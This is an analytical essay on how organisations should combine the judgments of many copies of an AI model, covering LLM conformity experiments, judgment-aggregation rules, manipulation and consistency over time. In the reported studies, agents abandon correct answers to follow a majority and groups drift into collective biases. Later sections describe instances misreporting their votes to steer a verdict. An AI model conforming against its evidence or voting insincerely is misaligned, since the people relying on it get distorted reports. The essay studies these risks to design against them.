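This solution depends on what List calls an underlying consensus, meaning that the members would agree if they had all the information. Copies given the same briefing may have this consensus, but it may be missing when one copy serves the buyer and another serves the seller. Each then has a reason to slant what it reports.

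### What instances do when they see each other's answers

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. All the agents in a group ran the same model, and each held one of two opinions with meaningless names such as "k" and "z". At each step the program picked one agent, showed it the other agents' opinions, listed under random agent names, and asked which opinion it would support. The agents had no memory, no instruction to agree, and no evidence for either opinion.

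In groups of 50, agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs, and agents running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, one formula fitted the chance that an agent picks the first opinion:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1].

Here m is the share of the group holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, from −1 to 1, and β is the "majority force". When the group is divided 60 to 40, an agent joins the larger side about 60 per cent of the time if β = 1 and about 82 per cent of the time if β = 3.75. In the second case, each switch to the larger side makes the next one more likely.

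A group of N agents agrees quickly if β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Since β usually falls as groups grow, each model has a group size beyond which unanimity becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, and found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000. These models date from 2023 and 2024. The limit rose exponentially with a model's score on a test of general knowledge, so current models can probably reach agreement in larger groups.

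The options in that experiment were arbitrary, so following the crowd did no harm. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* with subjects on which models have opinions. They used nine newer models, groups of 50 agents, and 100 pairs of opposed positions on subjects from immigration to energy. The same formula fitted once they replaced m with m + h, where h measures the model's own leaning.

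When the leaning is strong, the group follows it from any starting point. Gemma 3 27B agents always settled on renewable energy over fossil fuels. On a pair of positions about gender policy, groups of the same model moved to one position from an even start. When 35 of the 50 agents started on the other side, some groups stayed there, and when 45 did, virtually all stayed. A majority can hold a group against its own leaning in this way if β is above 1 and

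|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

At β = 2 the limit is about 0.27. A model just inside it picks its preferred position about 74 per cent of the time when the others are evenly divided, yet a group of its copies can stay on the opposite side for a very long time. The position such a group agrees on depends partly on the opinions its members started with. More than 60 per cent of the pairs met the condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

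Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied agents that meet in pairs and remember only their own last five meetings. In each round, two agents simultaneously choose one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. The team tested four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) on eleven pairs of words. Running live models in large groups would have cost too much, so they recorded each model's word probabilities for all 1,365 possible memories and simulated groups by sampling from them. The simulations closely matched checks with live models.

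In groups of 24, discussion sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created one where they had none. Single agents of all four models were almost equally neutral between "her" and "his", but QwQ and Phi groups converged on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups converged on "his".

Group size also mattered. A single GPT-4o agent had no preference between the words in one pair, but groups settled on the same word 60 per cent of the time with three agents, 72 per cent with 10, 98 per cent with 100 and always with 1,000. For another pair, Llama groups reversed the single agent's preference only when they had six or more agents. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Neither word is correct in these games, so the results do not measure accuracy. But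 they suggest that two departments of different sizes, staffed by the same model, could settle the same open question in opposite ways.

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested how exchanging arguments changes the moral judgments of copies of the same model. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, rated how acceptable an action was from 1 to 7, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies that talked for six rounds and tried to agree. On dilemmas about harming one person directly to save several, every model became more accepting after discussion. The odds of a higher rating rose by a factor of about 1.8 overall, and by about five for Gemma. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, such as by flipping a switch.

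All the copies had read the same dilemma, so they had no private evidence to share, and ideal reasoners in that position would have had nothing to learn from each other. The copies may have noticed considerations that each had missed alone, but the shift in the same direction in all six models is also consistent with copies tending to talk each other into things. The specific changes differed between models. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a rule when the benefit was large, and Llama groups also became more favourable to some choices with worse outcomes.

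Seeing other answers can also turn a correct judgment into a wrong one. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports an experiment by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia that adapted Solomon Asch's conformity tests of the 1950s. Models judged simple images, deciding, for example, which of two lines matched a third. Alone, they were right every time. When told in the prompt that a group of other participants had chosen the wrong line, they began to choose it too, even though they could see the image themselves. They did so more often if the others were described as scientists or judges than as children or chatbots.

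### Agreement on each question can add up to a contradiction

None of these experiments used linked questions, so we can only infer what they imply about consistency. The inference starts from the late-delivery example, in which three copies each read part of the correspondence. Suppose the company discusses each question separately, using fresh instances that have the same files and no memory of the other discussions. If the instances follow the majority, each discussion ends with a unanimous answer.

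| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1: signed contract; email accepting a later date | yes | no | no |
| Copy 2: letter withdrawing the offer; courier's log | no | yes | no |
| Copy 3: signed contract; courier's log | yes | yes | yes |
| All copies, after three separate discussions | yes | yes | no |
| One copy that reads all four documents | no | no | no |

The fourth row is the discursive dilemma again, but now no member dissents on any question. When everyone in a discussion follows the majority, the discussion is a slow majority vote on each proposition that also erases the minority view. Someone who audits the company by counting votes will find three unanimous decisions and no sign of a problem.

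The last row differs from the majority on both premises. The offer was withdrawn before anyone signed, and the buyer had accepted the later date. On each premise, only one copy held the decisive document, and the other two outvoted it. Pooling the evidence removes the contradiction and changes the findings.

Better reasoning within each discussion would not be enough to make the group consistent. Suppose, in the two-coin example, that copy 1 sees the first coin land heads and copy 2 sees the second land tails. When they discuss the first coin, copy 1 reports what it saw and both conclude that the coin is certainly heads. In a separate discussion of the second coin, both conclude that it is certainly tails. In a third, again between fresh instances, they agree that the chance of a match is 1/2. The copies reason correctly at every step and agree on every question, yet a group that is sure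 of heads and sure of tails should be sure that the coins do not match. The three conclusions rest on different evidence, because in each discussion the copies shared only what they needed to answer that question.

If members discuss all three questions in one conversation, they can notice the conflict, though the order of the questions may still affect how they resolve it.

### Can discussion bring members into line?

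List, the political theorist John Dryzek and others have argued that discussion can offer a way out of problems like this one. They hypothesise that it produces "meta-consensus", an agreement about what the disagreement is about, rather than unanimity. People first identify a common issue, such as the economy versus the environment. They then agree on how the options line up along it, and each person finds a favourite position and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and majority votes on rankings cannot form a cycle if everyone has them. This condition is the counterpart, for rankings, of members being able to stand in a row.

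The evidence comes from Deliberative Polls, in which 130 to 350 randomly chosen people receive balanced briefing papers, talk in groups for a weekend and answer the same questions before and after. List reports a study of nine polls on thirteen issues. Preferences tended to be closer to single-peaked afterwards. The shift was larger on subjects where opinions were less settled, such as energy provision in Texas, than on the future of the monarchy in Australia. It was also larger among participants who were better informed by the end.

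The polls show that discussion can help, but their results are a poor guide to groups of copies. Participants received the same balanced papers, so the organisers had pooled much of the evidence beforehand. They were also a varied sample of the public, whereas groups of like-minded people sometimes become more extreme when they talk, and few groups are as like-minded as copies of one model. Some agendas also have no single line along which members can be ordered by their views. The contract judges cannot be ordered this way, and discussion will not change that unless it changes a judge's view of a premise.

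List also proved a theorem about discussion that resembles the one about voting. He treats discussion as a function that takes everyone's views beforehand and gives everyone's views afterwards, and asks for five things:

- It works for any combination of rational starting views.
- Everybody's views are rational afterwards.
- If everyone agrees at the start, they still agree at the end.
- Members do not always ignore their own earlier views.
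- Views about any pair of options afterwards depend only on views about that pair before.

With three or more options, the only function that meets all five demands is one in which nobody ever changes their mind. A variant of this result holds for judgments. If the judges in the contract court discussed the case and each deferred to the majority on every question, all three would end up believing in a valid contract, a breach and no liability, which violates the demand for rational views.

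List would give up the last condition. Sensible discussion is "holistic", meaning that a judge's view on liability may depend on the others' views on the contract. This lets a member distort the result by misreporting a view on one question to influence another. Members with one goal have little reason to do this, so holistic discussion is less risky for copies with a single briefing than for most committees. But the copies have to discuss the questions together, which they can't do if they hold a separate meeting for each question.

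### Choosing what to share

When the files differ, the surest method is to merge them so that at least one instance reads every document. This settled both the coin case and the delivery dispute, and in Paliskara and colleagues' clinic tests, a single agent that took every call did better than a team with messaging, whichever of the five models was used. If ten instances each have a file and one instance reads all ten, the total is still ten readings, but if every instance reads everything, it is a hundred. A merged file may also be too long to read carefully, and confidentiality may forbid merging files from different clients. The group also loses some of its checks, because all its members now depend on the same documents and the same model's way of reading them. If several opinions on the merged file are still needed, each instance should record its complete judgment set before it sees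 anyone else's.

If files are too large or too sensitive to merge, the instances can exchange reasons instead, each passing on the facts that bear on the questions. This works only if they recognise those facts. The copy with the withdrawal letter has no reason to mention the date if it was asked only whether the goods were late, so every instance should have the full list of linked questions and should quote documents rather than describe them. Discussion takes several rounds of text from every member, and Keshmirian and colleagues found that it can shift judgments for reasons unrelated to the evidence. List notes that discussion may also make each member more reliable but their opinions less independent. A tally taken afterwards then overstates the support for the result.

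Exchanging votes takes almost no compute. It is a reasonable choice when the instances have read the same file and differ only by chance, because they have no evidence left to share. The organisation should collect the votes at the same time, since instances that can see a running count tend to join the larger side.

A member can also rely on another member's verdict, without seeing its evidence, if the other has seen everything it has. Stanford University's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with two detectives from the same police academy. If Alice knows that Bob knows everything she does, and knows what he has decided, she should decide the same. A copy can therefore adopt the verdict of a copy whose file contains its own, without reading the rest of that file. This reason doesn't apply to a majority of copies whose files only overlap with its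 own, however large the majority is.

Once instances have read the same documents, any remaining disagreement comes from chance variation or different briefings, and discussing the evidence further won't remove either.

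## Choose a rule for the disagreements that remain

Suppose seven instances have read the same contract file and recorded their judgments separately. Three find both a valid contract and a breach, so they find the defendant liable. Two find a contract but no breach, and two find a breach but no contract, so these four find no liability. The instances have no more evidence to share, and the organisation still needs one answer. *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation* (Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger, 2009) uses the same split for a city council voting on a new harbour.

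Five of the seven accept the contract, five accept the breach and only three accept liability, so majority voting gives the usual contradiction. Under List and Pettit's impossibility theorem, every other rule fails at least one of the theorem's conditions, and these rules do not all give the same verdict.

| Rule | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? | What the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
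| Majority vote on every question | yes | yes | no | Consistency |
| Premise-based | yes | yes | yes | Independence |
| Sequential priority (liability, then contract, then breach) | yes | no | no | Independence |
| Conclusion-based | no view | no view | no | Completeness |
| Threshold above two thirds | yes | yes | no view | Completeness |
| Distance-based | yes | yes | yes | Independence |
| Most common judgment set | yes | yes | yes | Independence |
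| One appointed member | member's view | member's view | member's view | Anonymity |

As before, independence lets only the votes on a question decide it, and anonymity gives all members equal votes.

### Let the reasons settle the verdict

Under the premise-based rule, the group votes on each reason by majority and then works out the verdict from the results. Both reasons pass by five votes to two, so the group finds the defendant liable, and the four instances that would have rejected liability never vote on it. The group's views are always consistent if the reasons are logically independent, as List notes. They are also complete if the reasons settle every other question.

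The cost is that the group can overrule most of its members on the verdict, or even all of them. In Pettit's example of the employee-owned company, the three owners vote on giving up a pay rise to pay for protection against electrocution:

| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
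| Employee 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Premise-based rule | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The opposite can happen when any one reason is enough. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List imagines legislators who all want to protect a natural habitat, but each for a different reason. A majority rejects each reason, so the premise-based rule leaves the habitat unprotected.

How bad these results are depends on how well the members judge the reasons. Suppose each employee has the same chance of being right about each condition, independently of the others, and each condition was as likely to hold as not before the vote. In a two-to-one vote, two opposing votes cancel out, which in effect leaves the evidence of one vote. If employees are right 70 per cent of the time, each condition then has a 70 per cent chance of holding, and all three hold with probability 0.7³, or 34 per cent, so the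 unanimous "no" was the better guess. The same calculation favours the premise-based rule in the contract case. A vote of five to two leaves a margin of three, which makes each reason 93 per cent likely, so the defendant is 86 per cent likely to be liable even though four of the seven instances disagree. If the instances were right only 55 per cent of the time, the probability of liability would be 42 per cent. The rule works best when the reasons pass by clear margins, and an organisation would be wise to review any case in which it overturns a unanimous verdict.

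Adding a requirement that unanimous views always stand cannot fix the rule. List reports a 2008 theorem by Mongin that, for a certain class of agendas, only dictatorial rules decide each basic proposition from the votes on it alone and also respect every unanimous judgment, including those on conclusions.

Somebody also has to decide which questions count as reasons. A sequential priority rule makes this choice explicit by ordering all the questions. The group adopts the majority's view on each question in turn, unless that view contradicts what it has already accepted, in which case it accepts whatever follows from its earlier views. Of the six possible orders in the contract case, the two that put liability last give the premise-based result. If the group votes on liability first, it finds no liability by four votes to three. If it then votes on the contract, it finds it valid by five to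 two and must conclude that there was no breach, although five instances found one. If it votes on the breach second, it must reject the contract instead. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose among three sets of findings.

List notes that some groups have good reason to decide questions in a particular order; a court, for example, should settle constitutional questions before ordinary ones. An organisation without such a reason should at least fix the order before anyone reads the file. When decisions are spread over months, the questions may just be taken in the order they came up.

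Bovens and Rabinowicz point out in *Democracy and Argument* that it also matters how detailed the questions are. Suppose a contract can be written or oral, and a breach can be late or faulty delivery. One member finds a written contract and late delivery, another finds an oral contract and faulty goods, and a third finds no contract and no breach. If they vote on the four detailed questions, each fails by two votes to one and the defendant wins, but if they vote only on whether there was a contract and whether there was a breach, both pass and the defendant loses.

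Dietrich and List recommend the same approach for estimates. In their GDP example, the group would multiply its median estimates of productivity and employment to get a GDP of 2,756 billion euros. If it treated GDP and employment as the basic quantities instead, it would report the median GDP estimate of 2,900 billion euros and a productivity of about 112 thousand euros per worker, not 106 thousand. Choosing the basic quantities is easy when some quantities clearly determine the others, but it may not be in a system such as the climate or an economy.

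The premise-based rule suits groups that must defend their reasons, such as a court or a promotions committee. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) note in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth* that a job applicant who was rightly turned down for a wrong reason can still contest the decision.

### Vote on the verdict alone

Under the conclusion-based rule, the seven instances vote only on whether the defendant is liable. Four vote no, so the defendant wins. The group takes no view on the contract or the breach, so it cannot contradict itself, but it also cannot explain its verdict or apply its reasoning to the next case.

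This is acceptable if only the action matters. List observes that citizens may agree that people have inalienable rights but disagree about where those rights come from. He argues that a state which took an official position on the source would alienate some of them for no gain. An organisation choosing between two suppliers may likewise gain nothing from an official position on the reasons for its choice.

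### Require more than a bare majority

Another rule is for the group to accept a proposition only if the share of members who support it exceeds some threshold, and otherwise to take no view. The group's views are always consistent if the threshold is at least (k − 1)/k, where k is the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set of propositions on the agenda.

To prove this, suppose the group accepted every proposition in a contradictory set. That set would contain a minimally inconsistent subset of at most k propositions, each accepted by more than (k − 1)/k of the members. Fewer than 1/k of the members would reject any given proposition in the subset. Since there are at most k propositions, the members who reject at least one would make up less than the whole group. At least one member would therefore accept them all and hold contradictory views, which the theory rules out.

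In the contract case, k is 3, so each finding needs more than two thirds of the votes, which means at least five of the seven instances. At most two instances can then reject any accepted proposition. Any three accepted propositions have at most six dissenters in total, so at least one instance accepts all three. The contract and the breach each get exactly five votes and pass. "Liable" gets three votes and "not liable" gets four, so the group takes no view on liability.

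The share of votes must exceed the threshold, because each of the contradictory findings in the original court of three judges had exactly two thirds of the votes. If the seven instances also voted on the law, the contradictory set would contain four propositions and the threshold would rise to three quarters, so five votes out of seven would not be enough.

The group's position on liability is odd, because it has accepted that there was a contract and a breach, and liability follows from those. If it then accepts liability, it has in effect adopted the premise-based verdict. List explains that if a group must accept whatever follows from its views, and the other conditions of the impossibility theorems hold, the only possible rules are oligarchies, in which the group accepts whatever all the members of some fixed subgroup accept.

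High thresholds also cause stalemate when many questions are linked. Suppose the copies check a product against ten safety requirements, all of which it meets, and each copy is right about each requirement 90 per cent of the time. The ten statements that the product meets a requirement and the statement "the product fails" cannot all be true, so the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. In a large group, about 90 per cent of the copies accept that the product meets each requirement, so the group will usually reach no view on most of them.

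Thresholds are a good choice if a wrong finding would do serious harm and a delay would do little. An organisation staffed by AI can pass a case to a person when the result is "no view".

### Adopt the nearest consistent view

Distance-based rules select a compromise. Gabriella Pigozzi brought them into judgment aggregation in 2006 from computer science, where researchers use the idea to repair inconsistent databases. The distance between two judgment sets is the number of questions on which they differ. For each consistent judgment set, the group adds up the distances to all its members' sets, then adopts the one with the lowest total.

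| Possible group view | Distance from the 3 that find both | Distance from the 2 that find only a contract | Distance from the 2 that find only a breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, breach, liable | 3 × 0 | 2 × 2 | 2 × 2 | 8 |
| Contract, no breach, not liable | 3 × 2 | 2 × 0 | 2 × 2 | 10 |
| No contract, breach, not liable | 3 × 2 | 2 × 2 | 2 × 0 | 10 |
| No contract, no breach, not liable | 3 × 3 | 2 × 1 | 2 × 1 | 13 |

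The group finds the defendant liable. This rule treats all the questions equally, so nobody has to decide which ones are reasons. It also protects unanimous verdicts better. In the workplace vote, buying the protection is a total distance of 6 from the employees' judgments, while any one employee's own set of judgments is a total distance of 4, so the employees keep the pay rise. More generally, if everybody rejects a conclusion that requires several reasons, accepting it is never the nearest view, because rejecting both the conclusion and one reason that somebody doubts is always nearer.

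Ties are the main practical drawback. In the workplace vote, the three employees' judgment sets tie, so the rule settles the decision but not the reasons for it. In the original court case, the three judges' views also tie, each with a total distance of 4, which leaves even the verdict open.

Hartmann and colleagues show that the distance-based rule lies between the premise-based and conclusion-based rules. If a disagreement about a reason has weight 1 and a disagreement about the verdict has weight t, then t = 0 gives the premise-based rule, t = 1 gives the distance-based rule above, and the rule becomes conclusion-based as t grows without limit. With the seven instances, "liable" has a total distance of 4 + 4t and its nearest rivals have 7 + 3t, so the group finds liability as long as the verdict counts for less than three times as much as a reason.

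A simpler rule adopts whichever complete judgment set the most members hold. Here that is "contract, breach, liable", which three members hold, while each of the other two sets has two supporters. Hartmann and Sprenger recommend this rule where voting on each reason would be awkward, as when a council chooses between complete draft motions. The group always adopts a set that at least one member holds. The workplace vote shows that the premise-based rule does not guarantee this. However, the simpler rule ignores how close the other members' views are to each other.

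### How often each rule is right

If the questions have true answers, the rules can be compared by how often they produce them. In List's example, members judge each of two reasons independently and are right about each 65 per cent of the time. When both reasons are true, only about 42 per cent of members accept both. Because this is less than a majority, adding members to a conclusion-based vote makes the group more likely to reject a true conclusion.

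Bovens and Rabinowicz give formulas for groups of any odd size. Let M be the probability that a majority is right about one reason. If the defendant is in fact liable, a premise-based group finds this with probability M². A conclusion-based group finds it only if a majority of its members each accept both reasons. Their formulas give these figures for members who are 65 per cent accurate, if each reason is as likely to hold as not:

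| Members | Finds liability when it is due: premise-based | Finds liability when it is due: conclusion-based | Right verdict overall: premise-based | Right verdict overall: conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 42% | 71% | 71% |
| 3 | 52% | 38% | 76% | 77% |
| 11 | 72% | 30% | 86% | 81% |
| 101 | over 99% | 6% | over 99% | 76% |

The two columns on finding liability also give the probability that the group reaches the right verdict for the right reasons, whatever the truth is. The premise-based rule always does better by that measure, because if a majority is right about both reasons, a majority is also right about each one. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that the conclusion-based rule can do better if a right verdict for a wrong reason also counts. This happens in small groups whose members are not very accurate, when the reasons seldom hold.

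The group of three in the table is an example, but its advantage means little, because the defendant is not liable in three cases out of four and the conclusion-based rule leans towards "not liable". A group that never found anyone liable would be right 75 per cent of the time. List objects to this way of scoring for the same reason, since a medical test that is always negative is useless even though it is nearly always right about a rare disease.

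Hartmann and colleagues calculated how accurate members must be for a large group to accept a true conclusion that depends on two reasons. Members must be right about each reason more than 50 per cent of the time under the premise-based rule, about 62 per cent under the distance-based rule, and about 71 per cent under the conclusion-based rule. Copies that are 65 per cent accurate could therefore use the distance-based rule but not the conclusion-based one. Hartmann and Sprenger show that the premise-based rule is also better than the most-common-set rule at getting every question right. With three members who are each 70 per cent accurate, the premise-based rule gets both reasons right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the most-common-set rule if the first member's view breaks ties, and 49 per cent for a single member.

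The choice may depend on which mistakes are worse. If a conclusion needs several reasons, the conclusion-based rule accepts it less often than the premise-based rule, so it produces fewer false findings of liability and more missed ones. A university guarding its reputation might prefer the conclusion-based rule in tenure decisions, as List suggests, while a candidate would not. But the premise-based rule can still be better when wrong acceptances are penalised more than wrong rejections. Hartmann and colleagues simulated 11 members who were 70 per cent accurate, with reasons that held 70 per cent of the time. They scored a right decision as 1, a wrong rejection as 0 and a wrong acceptance as −0.5 or −1, and the premise-based rule had the highest expected score with either penalty.

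All these results assume that members are better judges of the reasons than of the conclusion. List describes cases where the opposite is true. Suppose a board must decide whether a space shuttle is safe, which requires all three of its components to work, and one is faulty. Each expert has a 60 per cent chance of noticing that something is wrong, but blames the faulty component only 30 per cent of the time and each of the others 15 per cent. In a large group, a majority says that the shuttle is unsafe, but majorities also say that each component is fine. The board would therefore ground the shuttle under the conclusion-based rule but launch it under the premise-based rule. Instances that review a large program for faults could easily be in this position, so an organisation should test their accuracy on the overall question as well as on the parts.

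### Give different reasons to different members

A group can also assign each reason to a subgroup, which decides it by majority vote, and then derive the conclusion from the results. List calls this the distributed premise-based procedure in *Group knowledge and group rationality*. Members may judge better if they concentrate on one reason, but fewer of them vote on each. List calculates that, in a group of 50 with two reasons, members who were 60 per cent accurate when judging both need to be only about 64 per cent accurate on their own reason to make up for the smaller number of votes.

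The loss from using smaller groups is often even smaller for copies, because their errors overlap. If the correlation between two instances' errors is 0.5, 50 copies are equivalent to 1.96 independent votes and 25 copies to 1.92. The procedure also avoids the danger of having separate departments judge contract, breach and liability, because no department judges liability.

An organisation that mixes models of different ability can improve its vote on each reason by weighting the votes. According to List, the best weight for independent voters is proportional to log(r/(1 − r)), where r is the voter's accuracy. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time should outweigh two that are right 70 per cent of the time, but not three.

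### Why useful rules invite insincere votes

Rules that give up independence let a member change the result on one question by misreporting a view on another. Suppose the original court of three judges uses the premise-based rule. Judge A accepts the contract, sees no breach and thinks the defendant should win. If all three vote honestly, the defendant loses. If A pretends to reject the contract, only C accepts it, and the defendant wins.

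With seven instances, it takes two to do this. If both of those that found only a contract deny it, support for the contract falls from five votes to three. Under the distance-based rule, just one of these two can force a tie by claiming to have found a breach but no contract, because "liable" and "breach but no contract" then both have a total distance of 8.

Dietrich and List proved that a rule gives members no opportunity for manipulation if and only if it satisfies independence and monotonicity. Independence means that the group's view of a proposition depends only on members' votes on that proposition. Monotonicity means that extra support for a proposition never causes the group to drop it. Under both conditions, a member who wants the group to share their view gains nothing by lying. Majority voting and threshold rules satisfy both, but they can leave the group with contradictory or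 incomplete views. Premise-based and distance-based rules avoid that by giving up independence, so they are open to manipulation. A conclusion-based vote is safe from manipulation because members vote on only one question.

An opportunity to manipulate the result matters only if someone wants to use it. List distinguishes members who care mainly about the reasons, and so vote honestly on them, from members who care mainly about the verdict. If everyone cares only about the verdict, the four opponents of liability reject both reasons, each reason gets three votes out of seven, and the defendant wins. The premise-based rule then always gives the same verdict as the conclusion-based rule, but it leaves a false record of what the members believe.

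### Which costs fall when the voters are copies

Most of this theory is about people, so applying it to copies of one AI model is an inference. Copies with the same briefing and the same goal have no reason to defeat each other, so the main objection to the premise-based and distance-based rules, that members can vote tactically, seems much weaker for them. A shared goal doesn't rule out tactical voting, though. On a jury that convicts only by unanimous vote, jurors who all want the right verdict can still have a reason to ignore their own evidence. An organisation can make tactical voting hard by collecting each instance's judgments without telling it how they will be combined.

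Appointing one member also becomes more acceptable. Among people, the usual objection is that everyone deserves an equal say, and the colleagues who are passed over may resent it. If the seven instances have the same briefing and no interests of their own at stake, choosing one gives the others no grounds for complaint. The remaining drawback is lower accuracy, and the loss is large when errors are independent. In the table above, one instance finds liability in 42 per cent of the cases where it is due, compared with 72 per cent for eleven instances using the premise-based rule. If errors almost always coincide, as with the invented Model X, whose nine copies are equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes, a single instance is nearly as accurate and uses a ninth of the computing. The choice of instance still matters when they disagree, since three of the seven would find liability and four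 would not, so the organisation should pick one before it sees their answers.

The premise-based rule is also easier to enforce on software instances than on a public council. Hartmann and Sprenger point out that a council may insist on voting on the conclusion as well, and that usually nobody can force it to be consistent. Software can derive the conclusion from the instances' votes on the premises without asking them to vote on it.

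These advantages disappear if the instances serve different users. Suppose the two instances that found only a contract work for the defendant. They can win the case by voting that there was no contract, as two partisan judges could. An organisation in this position should either treat its instances like a committee of people with rival interests or let only instances with no client vote.

Shared errors are harder to deal with because they can make the best rule the worst. Suppose there was no valid contract, but the model tends to misread one clause, so each copy has a 70 per cent chance of finding that there was one. There was a breach, and each copy has an independent 65 per cent chance of recognising it. A single copy wrongly finds liability 0.7 × 0.65, or about 46 per cent, of the time. With 101 copies, the conclusion-based rule wrongly finds liability about 18 per cent of the time,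 and the premise-based rule over 99 per cent of the time. The premise-based rule makes the group more likely than a single copy to adopt the view of each premise that most copies tend towards, even when that view is mistaken. Changing the voting rule will not correct the misreading, so an organisation that relies on one premise in many cases should have a different model or a person check that premise.

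## Keep the group's views consistent over time

The rules for settling a disagreement assume that the linked questions come up together. Most organisations settle them months apart, often without noticing that one answer bears on another.

### A contradiction that no meeting sees

List and Pettit give the example of a political party. In January, after a majority vote, it announces that it will lower taxes if it wins office. In June another majority vote commits it to spending more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut spending on everything else. List and Pettit don't say how the members voted, so suppose the party has 100 voting members, all of whom agree that the party must not borrow to pay for its promises.

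| | January: lower taxes? | June: more for defence? | September: cut other spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 members | yes | yes | yes |
| 35 members | yes | no | no |
| 25 members | no | yes | no |
| Result | yes, 75 to 25 | yes, 65 to 35 | no, 60 to 40 |

The 35 would pay for the tax cut by shrinking the defence budget, and the 25 would pay for defence by raising taxes. Every member has a consistent plan and keeps to it all year. Yet the party promises lower taxes, a bigger defence budget and no spending cuts, without the money to pay for this.

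In the contract court, anyone looking at the votes on the day could have spotted the contradiction. Here each meeting had a single question and a clear result, so the contradiction appears only when someone compares the minutes of all three meetings, as in the table above. Comparing the September vote with each earlier decision separately would not reveal it, because refusing the cuts is compatible with the tax pledge alone and with the defence pledge alone.

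Pettit argues that a group can face the dilemma even if it never votes on reasons. Members of such a group often back the same policy on different grounds, so no single meeting has premises that could clash with a conclusion. But as the group makes more decisions, the earlier ones will eventually determine the answer to a new question, and so act as premises whether or not anyone meant them to.

### Vote, check the record, revise

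Members cannot prevent this just by keeping their own views consistent. A member who votes in September consults his or her own opinions, finds them consistent, and has no reason to suspect a problem. Pettit expects any agent that believes p, and learns that p implies q, either to accept q or to give up one of the other two beliefs. A group will do this only if its members know what it has already accepted and reason from that, even where they voted against it. The 25 members who opposed the tax cut in January have to ask in September what follows from a tax cut.

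As a procedure, Pettit's argument comes to this:

1. The members vote on the new question, and treat the result as provisional.
2. Somebody checks that result against everything on the group's record, taken together.
3. If it fits, the group adds it to the record.
4. If it doesn't, the group finds the entries that clash and gives something up, either the new view or an old one.
5. The group then corrects whatever depended on the view it gave up.

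The procedure always gives the group an answer. A consistent record must be compatible with at least one of the new proposition and its negation, because a record that ruled out both would contradict itself.

In September the party can restore consistency in three ways. It can accept the cuts, which overrules 60 members, drop the defence pledge, which overrules 65, or drop the tax pledge, which overrules 75. Accepting the cuts overrules the fewest members. Pettit has a different reason for usually standing by old decisions, because he thinks nobody would take seriously a group that dropped a past commitment every time it became awkward. He allows the party to revoke a pledge now and then, but not as a general practice.

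His argument concerns commitments that have become inconvenient, and it is weaker when the facts change. If tax receipts collapse in August, dropping the January pledge is ordinary learning. Members can tell the two situations apart only if the record contains the evidence and reasons for each decision as well as the result.

Majority votes on which repair to make can form a cycle, in which each repair loses to another. Suppose each camp most wants the repair that gives it its own programme. As their second choice, the 40 would drop the defence pledge, the 35 would drop the tax pledge and the 25 would accept the cuts. Then accepting the cuts beats dropping the defence pledge by 65 to 35, dropping the defence pledge beats dropping the tax pledge by 75 to 25, and dropping the tax pledge beats accepting the cuts by 60 to 40. The party therefore needs to decide beforehand who settles such a clash.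 List and Pettit suggest giving one person or a few people authority that applies only when the group's judgments conflict, with a right of appeal if enough members object. They compare this to company directors, whom a shareholder revolt can overturn.

A simpler procedure never reopens old decisions. It is a sequential priority rule that takes questions in the order they arise, so the earliest decisions carry the most weight. In the version that *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* takes from Peleg and Zamir, the group doesn't count votes on a question that its earlier decisions already settle.

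### Who gains from the order

If the party follows this simpler procedure, whichever question comes last never gets a real vote, because the first two answers settle it.

| Question left until last | What the party adopts | Whose programme this is |
|---|---|---|
| Other spending | Lower taxes, more for defence, cuts elsewhere | The 40 |
| Defence | Lower taxes, no more for defence, no cuts elsewhere | The 35 |
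| Taxes | No tax cut, more for defence, no cuts elsewhere | The 25 |

The smallest camp can get everything it wants without persuading anyone if the chair lets the tax question be postponed from January to October.

Such a process is path-dependent, meaning that its outcome depends on the order of the decisions. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, proved that this happens exactly when the views that the agent would express on the separate questions violate certain demands of rationality. The party is an example, because its three majority views contradict each other and the order determines which one is overridden. If 60 members had supported the cuts, the three views would have been consistent, no vote would have been overridden, and every order would have led to the same programme.

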